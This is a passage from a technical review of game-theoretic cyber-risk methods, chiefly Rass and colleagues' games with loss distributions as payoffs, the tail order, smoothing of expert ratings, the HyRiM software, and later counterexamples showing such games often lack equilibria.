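
The opposite mistake adds less to the defender's loss. If the true losses were 1, 90 and 100, a defender who used 1, 10 and 100 could lose 94.8 instead of 90.9.

Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive factor, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the strategy unchanged because both changes cancel out of the fraction. The codings 10, 20, 30 and 0, 1, 2 therefore give the same strategy as 1, 2, 3. In this game no other recoding does, because p = 1/(2 − t), where t = (M − L)/(H − L) is how far medium lies between low and high, as a fraction of the distance. Calculating a mixed strategy therefore requires losses measured on an interval scale.

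Rass and colleagues code their experts' ratings as 1, 2 and 3, which puts medium halfway between low and high. The midpoints of the euro bands in their table are €30,000, €125,000 and €600,000, which put medium only a sixth of the way up. Using these midpoints instead lowers p from 0.67 to 0.55.

The choice of zero matters when a modeller multiplies a rating by a control's failure rate, as in the loss formula. Suppose a control stops 70% of attacks that would otherwise cause a high loss. If low, medium and high are coded as 1, 2 and 3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which is below low. If they are coded as 0, 1 and 2, it is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is between low and medium. Using the midpoint of the high band in euros, it is 0.3 × €600,000 = €180,000, which is medium. Changing the zero point is safe only if the modeller shifts every outcome, including "no loss".

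### What does not depend on the coding

Some conclusions depend only on the order of the ratings, so they hold for any increasing numbers assigned to low, medium and high. For example, if one countermeasure is rated at least as good as a second against every attack, and better against some, the second is dominated and the defender can drop it. This does not extend to a countermeasure that is worse only than a mixture of others, because evaluating a mixture requires averaging the ratings, and the averages depend on the numbers chosen.

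Pure-strategy equilibria also stay the same whatever numbers replace the ratings, as long as higher ratings get higher numbers. A cell is such an equilibrium if its loss is the largest in its row, so the attacker has no reason to change attacks, and the smallest in its column, so the defender has no reason to change defences. Suppose patching leads to a medium loss against both attacks, while switching off a service leads to a high loss against the first and a low loss against the second. Patching against the first attack is then an equilibrium, so the defender should always patch.

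This holds only if losses with the same rating are equal. Suppose the two medium losses are €60,000 and €190,000, the high loss is €210,000 and the low loss is €20,000, all within Rass's bands. A defender who always patches can lose €190,000, while one who patches with probability 0.59 has an expected loss of at most about €121,000. Coarse ratings also affect BSI's comparison of ratings before and after a control. A control that reduces a loss from €190,000 to €60,000 leaves the rating at medium, but one that reduces it from €210,000 to €190,000 lowers the rating from high to medium.

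The game with medium and high in row one has no pure equilibrium, but its ratings still limit the defender's possible mixed strategies. Since t must lie between 0 and 1, p must lie between 0.5 and 1. The defender therefore knows to play row one more often than row two, but not how much more often.

### When experts disagree

For their worked example, Rass and colleagues give ratings from six imagined experts of the risk that remains after each countermeasure.

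| Attack and countermeasure | Low | Medium | High | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, patch | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Buffer overflow, switch off service | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Remote access, patch | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Remote access, switch off service | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Rass and colleagues use the whole spread of opinions as the payoff. It is simpler to average the answers in each row. With the coding 1, 2, 3, the average losses are 1.83 and 2.40 for patching and 2.75 and 1.60 for switching off the service, so the defender should patch with probability 0.67. The other two codings give 0.64 and 0.73, and every coding that keeps the ratings in order gives a probability between 0.63 and 0.75. The choice of numbers matters much less in this game than in the previous one because each average mixes several ratings. A modeller can run the same test on any game before asking the experts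 for better figures.

The missing answers matter more. Two experts gave no rating for switching off the service against a buffer overflow. Under the coding 1, 2, 3, the probability of patching would be 0.50 if both had said low and 0.69 if both had said high. Rass and colleagues nevertheless call missing answers an organisational inconvenience that causes no technical difficulty.

Rass would rather experts leave a rating blank than make an uninformed guess. He recommends polling them separately and anonymously through an online form, so that they can skip questions outside their field and need not defer to a superior, as they might in a meeting. The organisation can also poll outsiders, such as customers who can judge damage to its reputation. Every opinion counts equally, so no expert can overrule another, but a well-informed expert also carries no more weight than a poorly informed one.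 Rass warns that cautious people tend to overestimate risks and risk-takers to underestimate them, and he leaves the correction to unspecified statistical methods.

A shared measurement could reduce disagreement. Rass and colleagues suggest basing the rating on the number of steps between the intruder and the target: low risk for seven or eight steps, medium for three to six, and high for two or fewer. The rating can still be uncertain, even in their own three-machine network. An intruder who can run programs on the file server has three steps left on path 4 and two on path 5, so the risk is medium or high depending on which path the intruder chooses, which the defender cannot see.

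The same uncertainty exists before the attack begins. From the starting point, the longest path has five steps and the shortest has two, so the risk is already medium or high and "low" never applies. Distance also doesn't measure how difficult the steps are. An intruder who succeeds at each step with probability 0.9 completes five steps 59% of the time, while one who succeeds with probability 0.5 completes two steps only 25% of the time.

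### Numerical estimates are guesses too

Using ratings doesn't avoid guessing numbers, because a modeller who solves a game for a mixed strategy has to convert the ratings into numbers. Coding them as 1, 2 and 3 is a guess that medium lies halfway between low and high, and modellers usually make it without asking the people who would bear the loss. Defenders of ratings can argue that an expert who has no data will only invent a number, and Krisper accepts that some of the 24 problems, such as overlooked factors and slow feedback, also affect numerical methods.

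Those people can supply the missing number without putting a price on every loss. The modeller asks them to compare a certain medium loss with a gamble that brings a high loss with probability x and a low loss otherwise. The x at which they find the two equally bad is the fraction t from the formula above. If they can only place t between 0.2 and 0.4, the defender should play row one with a probability between 0.56 and 0.63, a much narrower range than the 0.5 to 1 that the ratings alone allow.

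People can also check numerical estimates against what happens. If an expert gives each of 20 controls a 70% chance of stopping an attack, and 14 of them do, the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as predicted. Nobody can check a rating of "medium" this way unless it stands for a defined range.

Calibration training gives people practice with questions whose answers the trainer knows, so that they learn how far to trust their own confidence. Krisper expects training to reduce but not eliminate bias and inconsistency, and offers no measurements of the improvement. Krisper follows Douglas Hubbard, who writes about measurement and risk, in considering quick feedback essential for learning. Security assessors rarely get such feedback, because the event they rated may be years away and they may have left by then. Good results on practice questions would therefore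 not show that someone can estimate the damage from an intrusion.

The evidence for structured methods of questioning experts is also thin. Rass describes the benefit of separate polling as well known but does not test it on security risks. In *Refining Stochastic Models of Critical Infrastructures by Observation*, Rass and Schauer (2019) object that modellers often ask experts for numbers the experts do not have. They suggest letting experts draw a rectangle on a chart of likelihood and impact, making it wider or taller the less certain they are, and having a computer read off the values. They concede that there is so far no scientific reason to expect drawings to give better estimates than direct questions.

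Rass and Schauer treat the result as a first guess and correct it through Bayesian updating, which revises a probability as observations come in. If an expert thinks a control works with probability 0.7, and it then works in k of n observed attacks, the new estimate is (0.7 + k)/(1 + n). The expert's opinion counts as much as one observation, so a single failure lowers the estimate to 0.35. A modeller who trusts the expert more can give the opinion the weight of ten observations, and the same failure lowers the estimate only to 7/11, or about 0.64.

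With enough observations, the estimate approaches the true value even if the first guess is poor, but Rass and Schauer recognise that the operator of a power grid or water supply cannot wait for hundreds of serious incidents. Stealthy intrusions can also bias the estimate, because the defender may record an unnoticed attack as a success for the control or not record it at all. If a control stops half of all attacks and the defender notices only half of the failures, the recorded success rate approaches 0.67 when unnoticed failures go unrecorded and 0.75 when they count as successes.

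## Games whose payoffs are probability distributions

The modeller in the previous section had to turn ratings into single numbers before solving the game, and the choice of numbers affected the result. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* introduced a way to avoid this step in 2015. Each cell of the table keeps a whole loss distribution, and the players compare distributions directly. The paper argues that security standards assume the right action has the intended effect, although in practice the effect is partly random. For example, a company can influence public opinion through its public relations but never fully control it. The proposal therefore treats the cost of repairing the damage from each pair of actions as a random quantity with a known distribution.

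### What an average leaves out

*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* uses the term "disappointment rate" for the probability that the actual loss exceeds the average loss. In the game with losses 3, 4, 6 and 2, this is the 56% given in the first section, because losses of 4 and 6, which have probabilities 0.48 and 0.08, both exceed the average of 3.6. A defender whose reserves or insurance cover only the average loss will therefore fall short on more than half of all days.

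The rate does not reflect how far a loss exceeds the average. A loss of 6 is only a sixth as common as a loss of 4, but it adds as much to the average excess (0.08 × 2.4 = 0.48 × 0.4) because it exceeds the average by 2.4 rather than 0.4. The rate is also a poor goal by itself. A defender who cared only about avoiding disappointment could do so by always suffering the largest possible loss, because a constant loss never exceeds its own average. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* therefore suggests using the rate only to choose between equilibria that are equally good on the main goal.

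When the cells contain fixed numbers, the rate of disappointing losses can jump. If the average in this game rose from just below 4 to exactly 4, losses of 4 would no longer count as disappointing, and the rate would fall from 56% to 8%. Nash's existence theorem does not cover games with such jumps because it requires payoffs that change continuously with the players' strategies. The article proves that the jumps disappear if each cell contains a continuous loss distribution.

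Rass and colleagues use the distributions of losses to determine which strategy is best. A defender who only wants to know the spread of losses does not need a new kind of game, because a modeller can solve an ordinary game for the average loss and then work out the spread.

### From ratings to loss distributions

For each pair of actions, the modeller first counts how many experts answered low, medium and high, then divides each count by the number of experts who gave an answer. For patching against a buffer overflow, the six experts' ratings in the previous section give probabilities of 1/3 for low, 1/2 for medium and 1/6 for high.

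The share of experts who expect a high loss can differ from the probability of a high loss. Suppose all six experts know that a patch stops an attack 70% of the time and that the loss is high otherwise. If asked for the most likely result, they would all answer "low", and the cell would give a high loss zero probability. Rass concedes in a footnote that treating opinions as observations of real losses is incorrect, but considers it the best available option. He also allows experts to assign probabilities to several outcomes. Here they could answer "low" with probability 0.7 and "high" with 0.3, which would solve the problem.

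*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* mentions other sources of loss distributions, such as insurers' models of natural hazards, computer simulations, and simple ranges in which every loss between two amounts is equally likely. For malware brought in on an employee's own device, Rass and colleagues suggest simulating how the infection spreads.

The next step combines the cells. If the defender takes action i with probability pᵢ and the attacker takes action j with probability qⱼ, the probability that the loss is at most r is

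F(r) = Σᵢⱼ pᵢqⱼFᵢⱼ(r)

where Fᵢⱼ(r) is the same probability within a single cell. The formula has the same form as the one for the average loss in an ordinary matrix game, but its result is a distribution. If both players in the six-expert example chose by tossing a fair coin, the probability of a high loss would be the average of the four cells' probabilities, (1/6 + 3/5 + 3/4 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.38.

### Ranking distributions by their largest losses

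The players need a rule that says which of two distributions is better. Rass and colleagues use the tail order, which they define through moments. The k-th moment of a random loss L is the average of its k-th power, written E(Lᵏ), so the first moment is the ordinary average. The defender prefers loss L₁ to loss L₂ if there is some number k₀ such that

E(L₁ᵏ) ≤ E(L₂ᵏ) for every k ≥ k₀.

The losses must have an upper limit, so that all the moments exist, and must be at least 1, because powers of smaller numbers shrink. High powers magnify the largest losses, which eventually outweigh everything else. The table compares a certain loss of 2 with a gamble that loses 1 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1.

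| Moment k | Certain loss of 2 | Gamble between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 25.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 73.8 |

From the sixth moment onwards, the gamble's moments are larger than those of the certain loss, so the tail order ranks the certain loss of 2 as better, even though the gamble's average loss is much smaller. The ranking would be the same if the probability of losing 3 were one in a million, but the gamble's moments would then be larger only from the 35th onwards.

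For rating categories, the tail order can be applied without moments. The distribution with the lower probability of the highest category is better. If these probabilities are equal, the probabilities of the next-highest category are compared, and so on. This rule uses only the order of the categories, so it gives the same result whether low, medium and high are coded as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 10 and 100. This is an advantage over averaging, which made the strategy depend on the coding.

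For continuous losses, the modeller compares the heights of the two probability curves at the cutoff, the largest loss under consideration, and prefers the lower curve. If the heights are equal, the modeller compares the slopes and then higher derivatives. Rass and colleagues also prove that if L₁ is preferred to L₂, then L₁ is less likely than L₂ to exceed any given loss above some threshold. The theorem does not specify the threshold, which may be close to the maximum.

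They justify this order by arguing that risk management is mostly about extreme events, since an organisation's normal resilience can absorb small ones. The drawback is that no reduction in ordinary losses can make up for even the slightest increase in the chance of the worst one. In one of their examples, a company must choose either one employee or a small team to protect its intellectual property. The team has more skills, but each member may rely on the others until nobody does the job. If the chance of losing everything is 2.0% with one employee and 2.1% with the team, the tail order ranks the single employee higher, even if lesser leaks affect 30% of projects with one employee and only 5% with the team.

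The tail order also changes the solution of the game with losses 3, 4, 6 and 2. The loss of 6 occurs only if the defender switches off the service, so under the tail order the defender patches every day and loses at most 4. This removes an 8% chance of losing 6 but raises the expected loss from 3.6 to 4, which many organisations might accept. But if patching led to a loss of 5.9 instead of 4 against remote access, the defender would still patch every day under the tail order. The attacker could then inflict a loss of 5.9 each time, whereas an ordinary mixed strategy would keep the expected loss to 4.26.

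The definition through moments lets Rass represent each distribution as a single hyperreal number. The hyperreals extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones, and they obey the same basic rules of arithmetic. He therefore expected the standard theorems of game theory to carry over to distributions, but this later turned out to be only partly true.

### Where to set the cutoff

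The modeller chooses the cutoff, and this choice can change the result. Rass gives an example with two defences and two attacks in which each player has one best action if the cutoff is 10. With a cutoff of 6, the defender should instead mix the two defences with probabilities 0.751 and 0.249.

Rass suggests choosing the cutoff to match the organisation's priorities. A company with reserves of €50,000 could set it there, since it could not absorb a larger loss. The method then removes all losses above €50,000 and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1 again. He expects the scaling to count against a defence that often leads to losses above the cutoff, because it raises that defence's curve at the cutoff.

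Discarding losses above a cutoff can make the method prefer a defence that risks much larger losses. Suppose one defence leads to a loss of either €10,000 or €1 million with equal probability, and another always leads to a loss of €40,000. If losses above €50,000 are discarded, the first defence appears to cost €10,000 for certain, so the method prefers it. Grouping all losses above the cutoff into a single top category would avoid this error because their probability would still count.

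Rass and colleagues acknowledge that a different cutoff can reverse a preference. They advise modellers to try comparisons, look for counter-intuitive results and adjust the cutoff. This catches obvious mistakes, but it also lets the modeller's expectations influence the answer.

### Solving the game by fictitious play

The 2017 method finds the players' strategies by fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in ordinary zero-sum games these averages approach an equilibrium.

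For example, suppose the attacker starts with the buffer overflow in the game with losses 3, 4, 6 and 2. The defender's best reply is to patch, and the attacker's best reply to patching is remote access. The total loss from one attack of each kind is 3 + 4 = 7 with patching and 6 + 2 = 8 with the service switched off, so the defender patches again. The attacker uses remote access again, which brings the totals to 11 and 10, so the defender switches off the service. The attacker then returns to the buffer overflow, and so on.

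After ten rounds, with ties broken in favour of patching and the overflow, the defender has patched 9 times and the attacker has used the overflow in 4 of 11 moves. The resulting strategies, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.36, 0.64), are already fairly close to the exact ones, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The defender's mixture guarantees an expected loss of at most 3.8 and the attacker's guarantees at least 3.45, so the value of the game lies between these two figures.

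In a game over distributions, the players choose their replies by the tail order. Rass and colleagues first make a table of the curves' heights at the cutoff and play the game on that table. They use tables of the slopes and higher derivatives only when heights are equal. Nobody knows how to carry out general hyperreal arithmetic on a computer, but this procedure suits hyperreal numbers because it needs only comparisons and sums. It can fail when the cells cover different ranges of losses, so they smooth every histogram into a curve that covers the whole range.

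### The six-expert example

Their smoothing method codes the ratings as 1, 2 and 3, places a bell curve over each expert's rating and averages the curves. With N ratings x₁, …, x_N, the height of the smoothed curve at x is

f(x) = (1/(Nh)) Σₖ K((x − xₖ)/h), where K(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π).

The bandwidth h is the width of the bell curves. A small bandwidth gives tall, narrow peaks and a large one gives low, wide ones. Rass and colleagues set it separately for each cell by Silverman's rule, a common rule of thumb in statistics:

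h = 0.9 × min(s, IQR/1.34) × N^(−1/5)

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratings and IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data.

Four experts rated switching off the service against a buffer overflow, and their answers were 3, 3, 3 and 2. The standard deviation is 0.5 and the interquartile range is 0.25, so h = 0.9 × 0.187 × 0.758 ≈ 0.127. At a loss of 3, each of the three "high" ratings contributes the peak height of its bell curve, K(0) = 0.399, and the "medium" rating contributes almost nothing. The curve's height there is therefore 3 × 0.399/(4 × 0.127) ≈ 2.35. It can exceed 1 because probability is the area under the curve, not its height. The table gives the results for all four cells.

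| Countermeasure and attack | Answers | Share rating "high" | Bandwidth | Height at "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, buffer overflow | 6 | 1/6 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Patch, remote access | 5 | 3/5 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Switch off service, buffer overflow | 4 | 3/4 | 0.13 | 2.35 |
| Switch off service, remote access | 5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Rass and colleagues set the cutoff at 3, the highest rating, and ran 1,000 rounds of fictitious play. They obtained the strategies (0.875, 0.125) for the defender and (0.238, 0.762) for the attacker, who should use the buffer overflow about a quarter of the time. If both follow these strategies, the experts' ratings imply a high loss with probability 0.46, a medium one with probability 0.30 and a low one with probability 0.24.

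The four heights form an ordinary matrix game, so the result is easy to check. If the defender patches with probability p, the mixed curve's height at "high" is 0.20p + 2.35(1 − p) against the buffer overflow and 0.51p + 0.01(1 − p) against remote access. These are equal at p ≈ 0.88, which agrees with the published strategy. The attacker's exact probability of using the overflow is 0.19, below the published 0.238, probably because fictitious play was still approximate after 1,000 rounds.

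### How smoothing changes the advice

The category form of the tail order applies to the same ratings without smoothing. The defender then minimises the probability of a high loss, which is p/6 + 3(1 − p)/4 against the buffer overflow and 3p/5 against remote access. The two probabilities are equal, at about 0.38, when p = 45/71 ≈ 0.63. No other strategy does as well, so the lower categories are not needed to break a tie.

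The experts' ratings therefore support patching 63% of the time, but smoothing them raises this to 88%. The published strategy is also worse under the tail order. If the attacker uses remote access, patching 88% of the time leads to a high loss with probability 0.875 × 3/5 ≈ 0.53, compared with at most 0.38 when patching 63% of the time.

| Method | Probability of patching | Greatest probability of a high loss |
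|---|---|---|
| Shares of "high" ratings | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Average ratings, coded 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Smoothing, same bandwidth of 0.35 in each cell | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Smoothing, separate bandwidths, exact solution | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Smoothing, separate bandwidths, as published | 0.875 | 0.53 |

The separate bandwidths cause the difference. A bell curve with bandwidth h peaks at 0.399/h, so a rating counts for more in a cell with a small bandwidth. The share of "high" ratings is 3/4 for switching off the service against an overflow and 3/5 for patching against remote access, a ratio of only 1.25. But the first cell has about a quarter of the second's bandwidth, which makes its curve 4.6 times as high. The defender therefore avoids switching off the service mainly because the experts agreed more closely about it.

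More pessimistic ratings can even make a countermeasure look better. Suppose the two experts who did not rate switching off the service against an overflow had both answered "high", so that five out of six gave that rating. The interquartile range would then be zero, and R, the statistics program that Rass and colleagues used, would calculate the bandwidth from the standard deviation alone. The bandwidth would double to 0.26, the height would fall from 2.35 to 1.29, and the recommended probability of patching would fall from 0.88 to 0.80. The defender would therefore switch off the service more often because of two more pessimistic ratings. Calculated from the shares alone, the probability of patching would rise from 0.63 to 0.66, as it should.

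The cutoff matters just as much, even when the experts' ratings stay the same. If "high" covers everything from 2.5 to 3.5, a modeller could reasonably set the cutoff at 3.5, the top of that band. At that point, the narrow curve for switching off the service against an overflow has fallen almost to zero, while the wider curves for patching have not. Switching off the service therefore looks better against both attacks, and the defender should never patch. With a cutoff of 3.3, the defender should patch about a third of the time.

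Smoothing moves the recommendation by 25 percentage points in Rass and colleagues' own example. They acknowledge that it adds some error, but suggest that this may not matter much because the ratings are subjective. Silverman's rule is also a poor fit for these data, because it is meant for continuous measurements with a roughly bell-shaped distribution and the data here are four to six answers on a three-point scale.

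A better argument for some smoothing, which Rass makes, is that an expert who rates a risk as 3 out of 5 is not ruling out 2 or 4, and a bell curve around the 3 allows for them. He proposes a wider bandwidth for less certain experts, but Silverman's rule measures how much the experts differ from each other, not how sure each one is. If six hesitant experts all said "medium", they would appear perfectly certain.

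Rass also describes a version of smoothing for categories, which spreads part of each rating's weight to neighbouring categories. It compares areas under the curve instead of heights, so a narrow curve gains much less influence. With the same separate bandwidths, the recommended probability of patching is 0.68 if the modeller rescales the weights to fit the three categories and 0.72 otherwise, so most of the distortion comes from comparing heights.

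### Smoothing and zero-day attacks

Rass and colleagues see a further benefit in smoothing. Bell curves never quite reach zero, so the smoothed curve gives some probability to losses above the highest rating in the cell. They interpret this extra tail as the probability of a zero-day attack. Since the tail order favours distributions with little weight on large losses, they conclude that their strategy automatically minimises this probability.

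The size of the tail depends almost entirely on the number of "high" ratings. A bell curve centred on 3 has half its area above 3, whatever its bandwidth. When both players follow the published strategies, the experts' ratings imply a high loss with probability 0.46, and the area above 3 is 0.23, almost exactly half of that. The same ratings would produce the same tail whether the software had no history of unknown flaws or was full of them.

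The bandwidth determines how far the tail extends. For switching off the service against an overflow, three quarters of the ratings are "high" and the probability of a loss above 3.5 is about 0.003%. For patching against remote access, only three fifths of the ratings are "high", but the probability is about 9% because the experts disagreed more, which widens the bandwidth.

The definition produces odd results in cells without a "high" rating. For remote access when the service is off, no expert expected more than a medium loss, rated 2. Every loss above 2 therefore counts as a zero-day attack, and the calculated probability of such an attack is 30%.

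The published strategy also does not minimise the probability of a loss above 3, because it minimises the height of the density curve at 3 rather than the area under the curve beyond 3. Under this strategy, the defender patches with probability 0.875 and has a 27% chance of such a loss if the attacker uses remote access. Patching with probability 0.63 would reduce the greatest value of this chance, across the attacker's options, to 19%.

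Rass and colleagues write that a modeller can allow more for zero-day attacks by adding more pessimistic ratings. This is a reasonable precaution, but it rests on the modeller's caution, not evidence about unknown flaws. A zero-day attack also need not cause an unusually large loss, since the term refers only to how the attacker gets in. The separate column for unlisted attacks described earlier represents zero-day attacks more directly.

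### The HyRiM software

The theory grew out of HyRiM (Hybrid Risk Management for Utility Networks), an EU-funded research project led by the Austrian Institute of Technology. A free R package named after the project turns ratings or other data into loss distributions, builds the game and calculates the players' strategies. It can also report the average loss, the probability of a loss in a given category or above, and the level that losses stay below 95% of the time.

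Rass suggests that an outside contractor could run the calculation without learning the company's weaknesses. The company would label its threats T1, T2 and so on, and its countermeasures C1, C2 and so on. It could also add duplicate rows and columns to hide how many of each it has.

Later versions of the *HyRiM* software differ from the method in the 2017 article. According to the manual by Rass, Koenig and Alshawish (2022), version 2.0.0 replaced fictitious play with linear programming, which gives exact solutions instead of approximate ones. Smoothing of rating categories is now off by default. With these settings, the six experts' ratings should lead to patching 63% of the time, provided the user specifies that the data are categories. Otherwise, the software treats them as continuous measurements and fits bell curves with separate bandwidths, as before. The software can also calculate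 a solution's disappointment rate but cannot search for the strategy that minimises it.

Evidence from working utilities is harder to find. The manual's examples use artificial data, and Rass's 2017 report explains how a company could test the method but gives no results. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* does cite a 2021 doctoral thesis in which Ali Alshawish applies such games to security surveillance and weighs the area covered against the inconvenience to people at work.

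Rass proposes that a company test the method by counting severe incidents over equally long periods before and after adopting it. The company first decides what counts as severe, and it must count a long intrusion as one incident even if the damage appears in several places. A statistical test then shows whether the fall in numbers is larger than chance would explain.

Few companies would have enough severe incidents to judge the method by comparing the numbers before and after adopting it. A fall from four incidents to two, or a larger one, would occur by chance about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. For a halving to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the company would need about 20 severe incidents before the change and 10 after it. The threats and the company's other defences may well change in that time, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of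 those changes from the effect of the method.

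## When distribution-valued games have no equilibrium

The method in the previous section assumes that players can reach an equilibrium when they compare losses by the tail order, as they can when they compare average losses. Bürgin showed in a 2020 bachelor's thesis at the University of Passau, *Distribution-Valued Games*, that under the tail order they usually cannot. In *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* (2021), Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth then refuted four claims from the papers in which Rass and his co-authors had developed the theory since 2015.

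### Four claims about the tail order

The claims concern losses that have an upper limit and either take separate values or have a continuous density curve.

- **The tail order ranks every pair of distributions.** Bürgin and colleagues construct two smooth density curves that cross infinitely often as they approach the largest loss. Higher moments give more weight to losses near the maximum, so the comparison between the two distributions reverses again and again and never settles. Each curve has only one peak, so neither looks unusual by itself.
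- **Different distributions have different hyperreal numbers.** A hyperreal number represents an infinite sequence, here the moments, and two sequences give the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. A rule called an ultrafilter determines which sets count as large. Bürgin and colleagues find two different distributions with infinitely many moments in common, and some ultrafilters give both the same number. Other ultrafilters keep all distributions apart, but the ranking of some pairs still depends on which one the modeller picks.
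- **The worse distribution has the higher density near the largest loss.** A curve that stays higher all the way to the maximum does have larger moments eventually, but larger moments do not require such a curve. Bürgin and colleagues start with a series of losses that approach the maximum. They raise each loss slightly, lower its probability slightly and move the spare probability to a small loss. Every moment increases, yet neither distribution remains the more likely to exceed a given loss as that loss approaches the maximum.
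- **Every game has an equilibrium.** This fails even with two actions for each player and three categories of loss.

Infinitely many crossings are rare in practice, and *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* points out that no computer can represent them. The same three critics joined Rass, König and Schauer in proposing a repair in *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (2021), which allows only density curves made of finitely many polynomial pieces. Two such curves can cross only finitely often, so the tail order ranks every pair and no longer depends on the ultrafilter.

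Polynomial pieces can approximate any continuous density as closely as the modeller likes. But many approximations are equally close, and the ranking can depend on which one the modeller chooses. The approximation can also be laborious. In a test by Rass and colleagues, getting within 0.1 of one density curve took a polynomial of order 2,456. They suggest dividing the losses into categories instead, which avoids these difficulties, although the game can still lack an equilibrium.

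### A game with three loss levels

In the counterexample by Bürgin and colleagues, each cell gives the probabilities of a low, a medium and a high loss. The rows of the table here are the defender's actions.

| Low, medium, high | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| First defence | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Second defence | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |

Under the tail order, both players care most about the probability of a high loss. Any equilibrium of the whole game must therefore also be an equilibrium for high losses alone, since otherwise one player could gain by changing strategy. If the defender uses the first defence with probability p, the probability of a high loss is 0.1 + 0.4p under the first attack and 0.5 − 0.4p under the second. These are equal at p = 0.5. By the same calculation, the attacker must use each attack half the time, and the probability of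 a high loss is then 0.3.

With these strategies, a medium loss has probability 0.2. If the attacker uses only the first attack, the probability of a high loss stays at 0.3, but that of a medium loss rises to (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. The attacker therefore gains by changing. The defender could gain too, since using only the first defence lowers the probability of a medium loss to 0.15. No other pair of strategies is stable for high losses, so the game has no equilibrium. (Bürgin and colleagues print the probability of a low loss after the attacker's change as 0.35. It should be 0.45, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

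### Why the failure is common

In an ordinary game, a player who mixes actions at equilibrium expects the same result from each and so has no reason to change. Under the tail order, the actions are equally good only for the highest category, so the player can gain in the next one by switching between them. An equilibrium in which both players mix would need the same probabilities to balance every category at once, which would be a coincidence. Bürgin proves that almost all games of this kind have an equilibrium only if they have a pure one. Games with two outcomes, such as "attack stopped" and "attack succeeds", avoid this problem because they have no middle category in which a player could gain by switching.

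Pure equilibria become rare as tables grow. If the probabilities of a high loss in a table with m rows and n columns are independent random numbers, a pure equilibrium exists with probability m!n!/(m + n − 1)!. This is 67% for a 2 by 2 table but only 2.4% for four countermeasures against eight attack paths. Real tables are less random. For example, a pure equilibrium always exists if one countermeasure works best against every attack.

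The six-expert game from the previous section has no equilibrium either. If both players choose the probabilities that balance the risk of a high loss, the attacker can raise the probability of a medium loss from 0.38 to 0.41 by using only the buffer overflow.

### Equilibria with infinitely small probabilities

The 2025 correction by Rass and colleagues still states that equilibria exist under the tail order, but this is true only if the players can use hyperreal probabilities, which may be infinitely small. In the game with losses 3, 4, 6 and 2, for example, suppose both players judge each loss by its k-th power, so that the cells contain 3ᵏ, 4ᵏ, 6ᵏ and 2ᵏ. For any fixed k, this is an ordinary game with an ordinary equilibrium.

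| Power k | Probability of switching off the service | Probability of a buffer overflow attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Both probabilities eventually shrink in proportion to (2/3)ᵏ but never reach zero. The tail order corresponds to an infinitely large k, so both are infinitely small at its equilibrium. They cannot be exactly zero, because if the attacker never used the overflow, the defender would switch off the service and lose 2 instead of 4, and the attacker would then return to the overflow.

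No administrator can follow a schedule that includes an infinitely small probability. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* explains that fictitious play cannot find such a schedule either, because it would need infinitely many rounds.

### What the lexicographic equilibrium guarantees

In their corrected paper of 2022, Rass and colleagues therefore use a different solution, the lexicographic equilibrium. It applies the earlier procedure for strictly ranked goals to loss categories. Let hᵢⱼ and mᵢⱼ be the probabilities of a high and a medium loss when the defender takes action i and the attacker takes action j. The defender chooses the probabilities pᵢ in two steps:

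1. Find the smallest v₁ for which some strategy satisfies Σᵢ pᵢhᵢⱼ ≤ v₁ for every attack j.
2. Among the strategies that achieve this, find the smallest v₂ for which Σᵢ pᵢmᵢⱼ ≤ v₂ for every attack j.

With more categories, the defender continues in the same way. Both limits hold for every attack and so for any mixture of attacks. In the counterexample, the defender uses each defence half the time, and the limits are v₁ = 0.3 and v₂ = 0.25. They hold whatever the attacker's goals are, provided that the table lists every attack with the correct probabilities.

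This guarantee is weaker than the one in the corrected paper. Rass and colleagues treat the loss distribution at the solution as a limit on the probability of each loss category, starting with the highest. In the counterexample, that distribution gives a medium loss probability 0.2, but the attacker can raise it to 0.25 without reducing the probability of a high loss. The distribution therefore gives a reliable limit only for the highest category, and the defender should use v₂ for a medium loss.

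Without an ordinary equilibrium, the defender also loses the usual reason to expect the attacker to keep to the computed strategy. Rass and colleagues reply that a player who changes strategy to gain in a lower category gives the opponent a chance to gain in a higher one. If the attacker uses only the first attack, the defender can switch to the second defence and cut the probability of a high loss from 0.3 to 0.1. But this deters only an attacker who expects the defender to notice the change, which is doubtful in a stealthy intrusion. Switching is also risky for the defender, because the attacker could then move to the second attack and cause a high loss with probability 0.5.

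*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* defends the name "equilibrium" by defining the solution as a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, one category at a time. No pair of strategies in the counterexample meets this definition as printed. If the attacker mixes equally, every defence is equally good for high losses, but the first defence alone is best for medium losses, so an equal mixture is not a best reply. The existence proof uses a narrower condition, which lets each player choose only among equilibrium strategies for the higher category. A solution then always exists, but its strategies are not best replies in the usual sense.

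Two strategies rarely have the same probability of causing a loss in the worst category, so the defender's choice usually depends only on that probability in each cell. Rass and colleagues, however, introduced loss distributions to avoid reducing each cell to a single number.

### Cutting losses into segments

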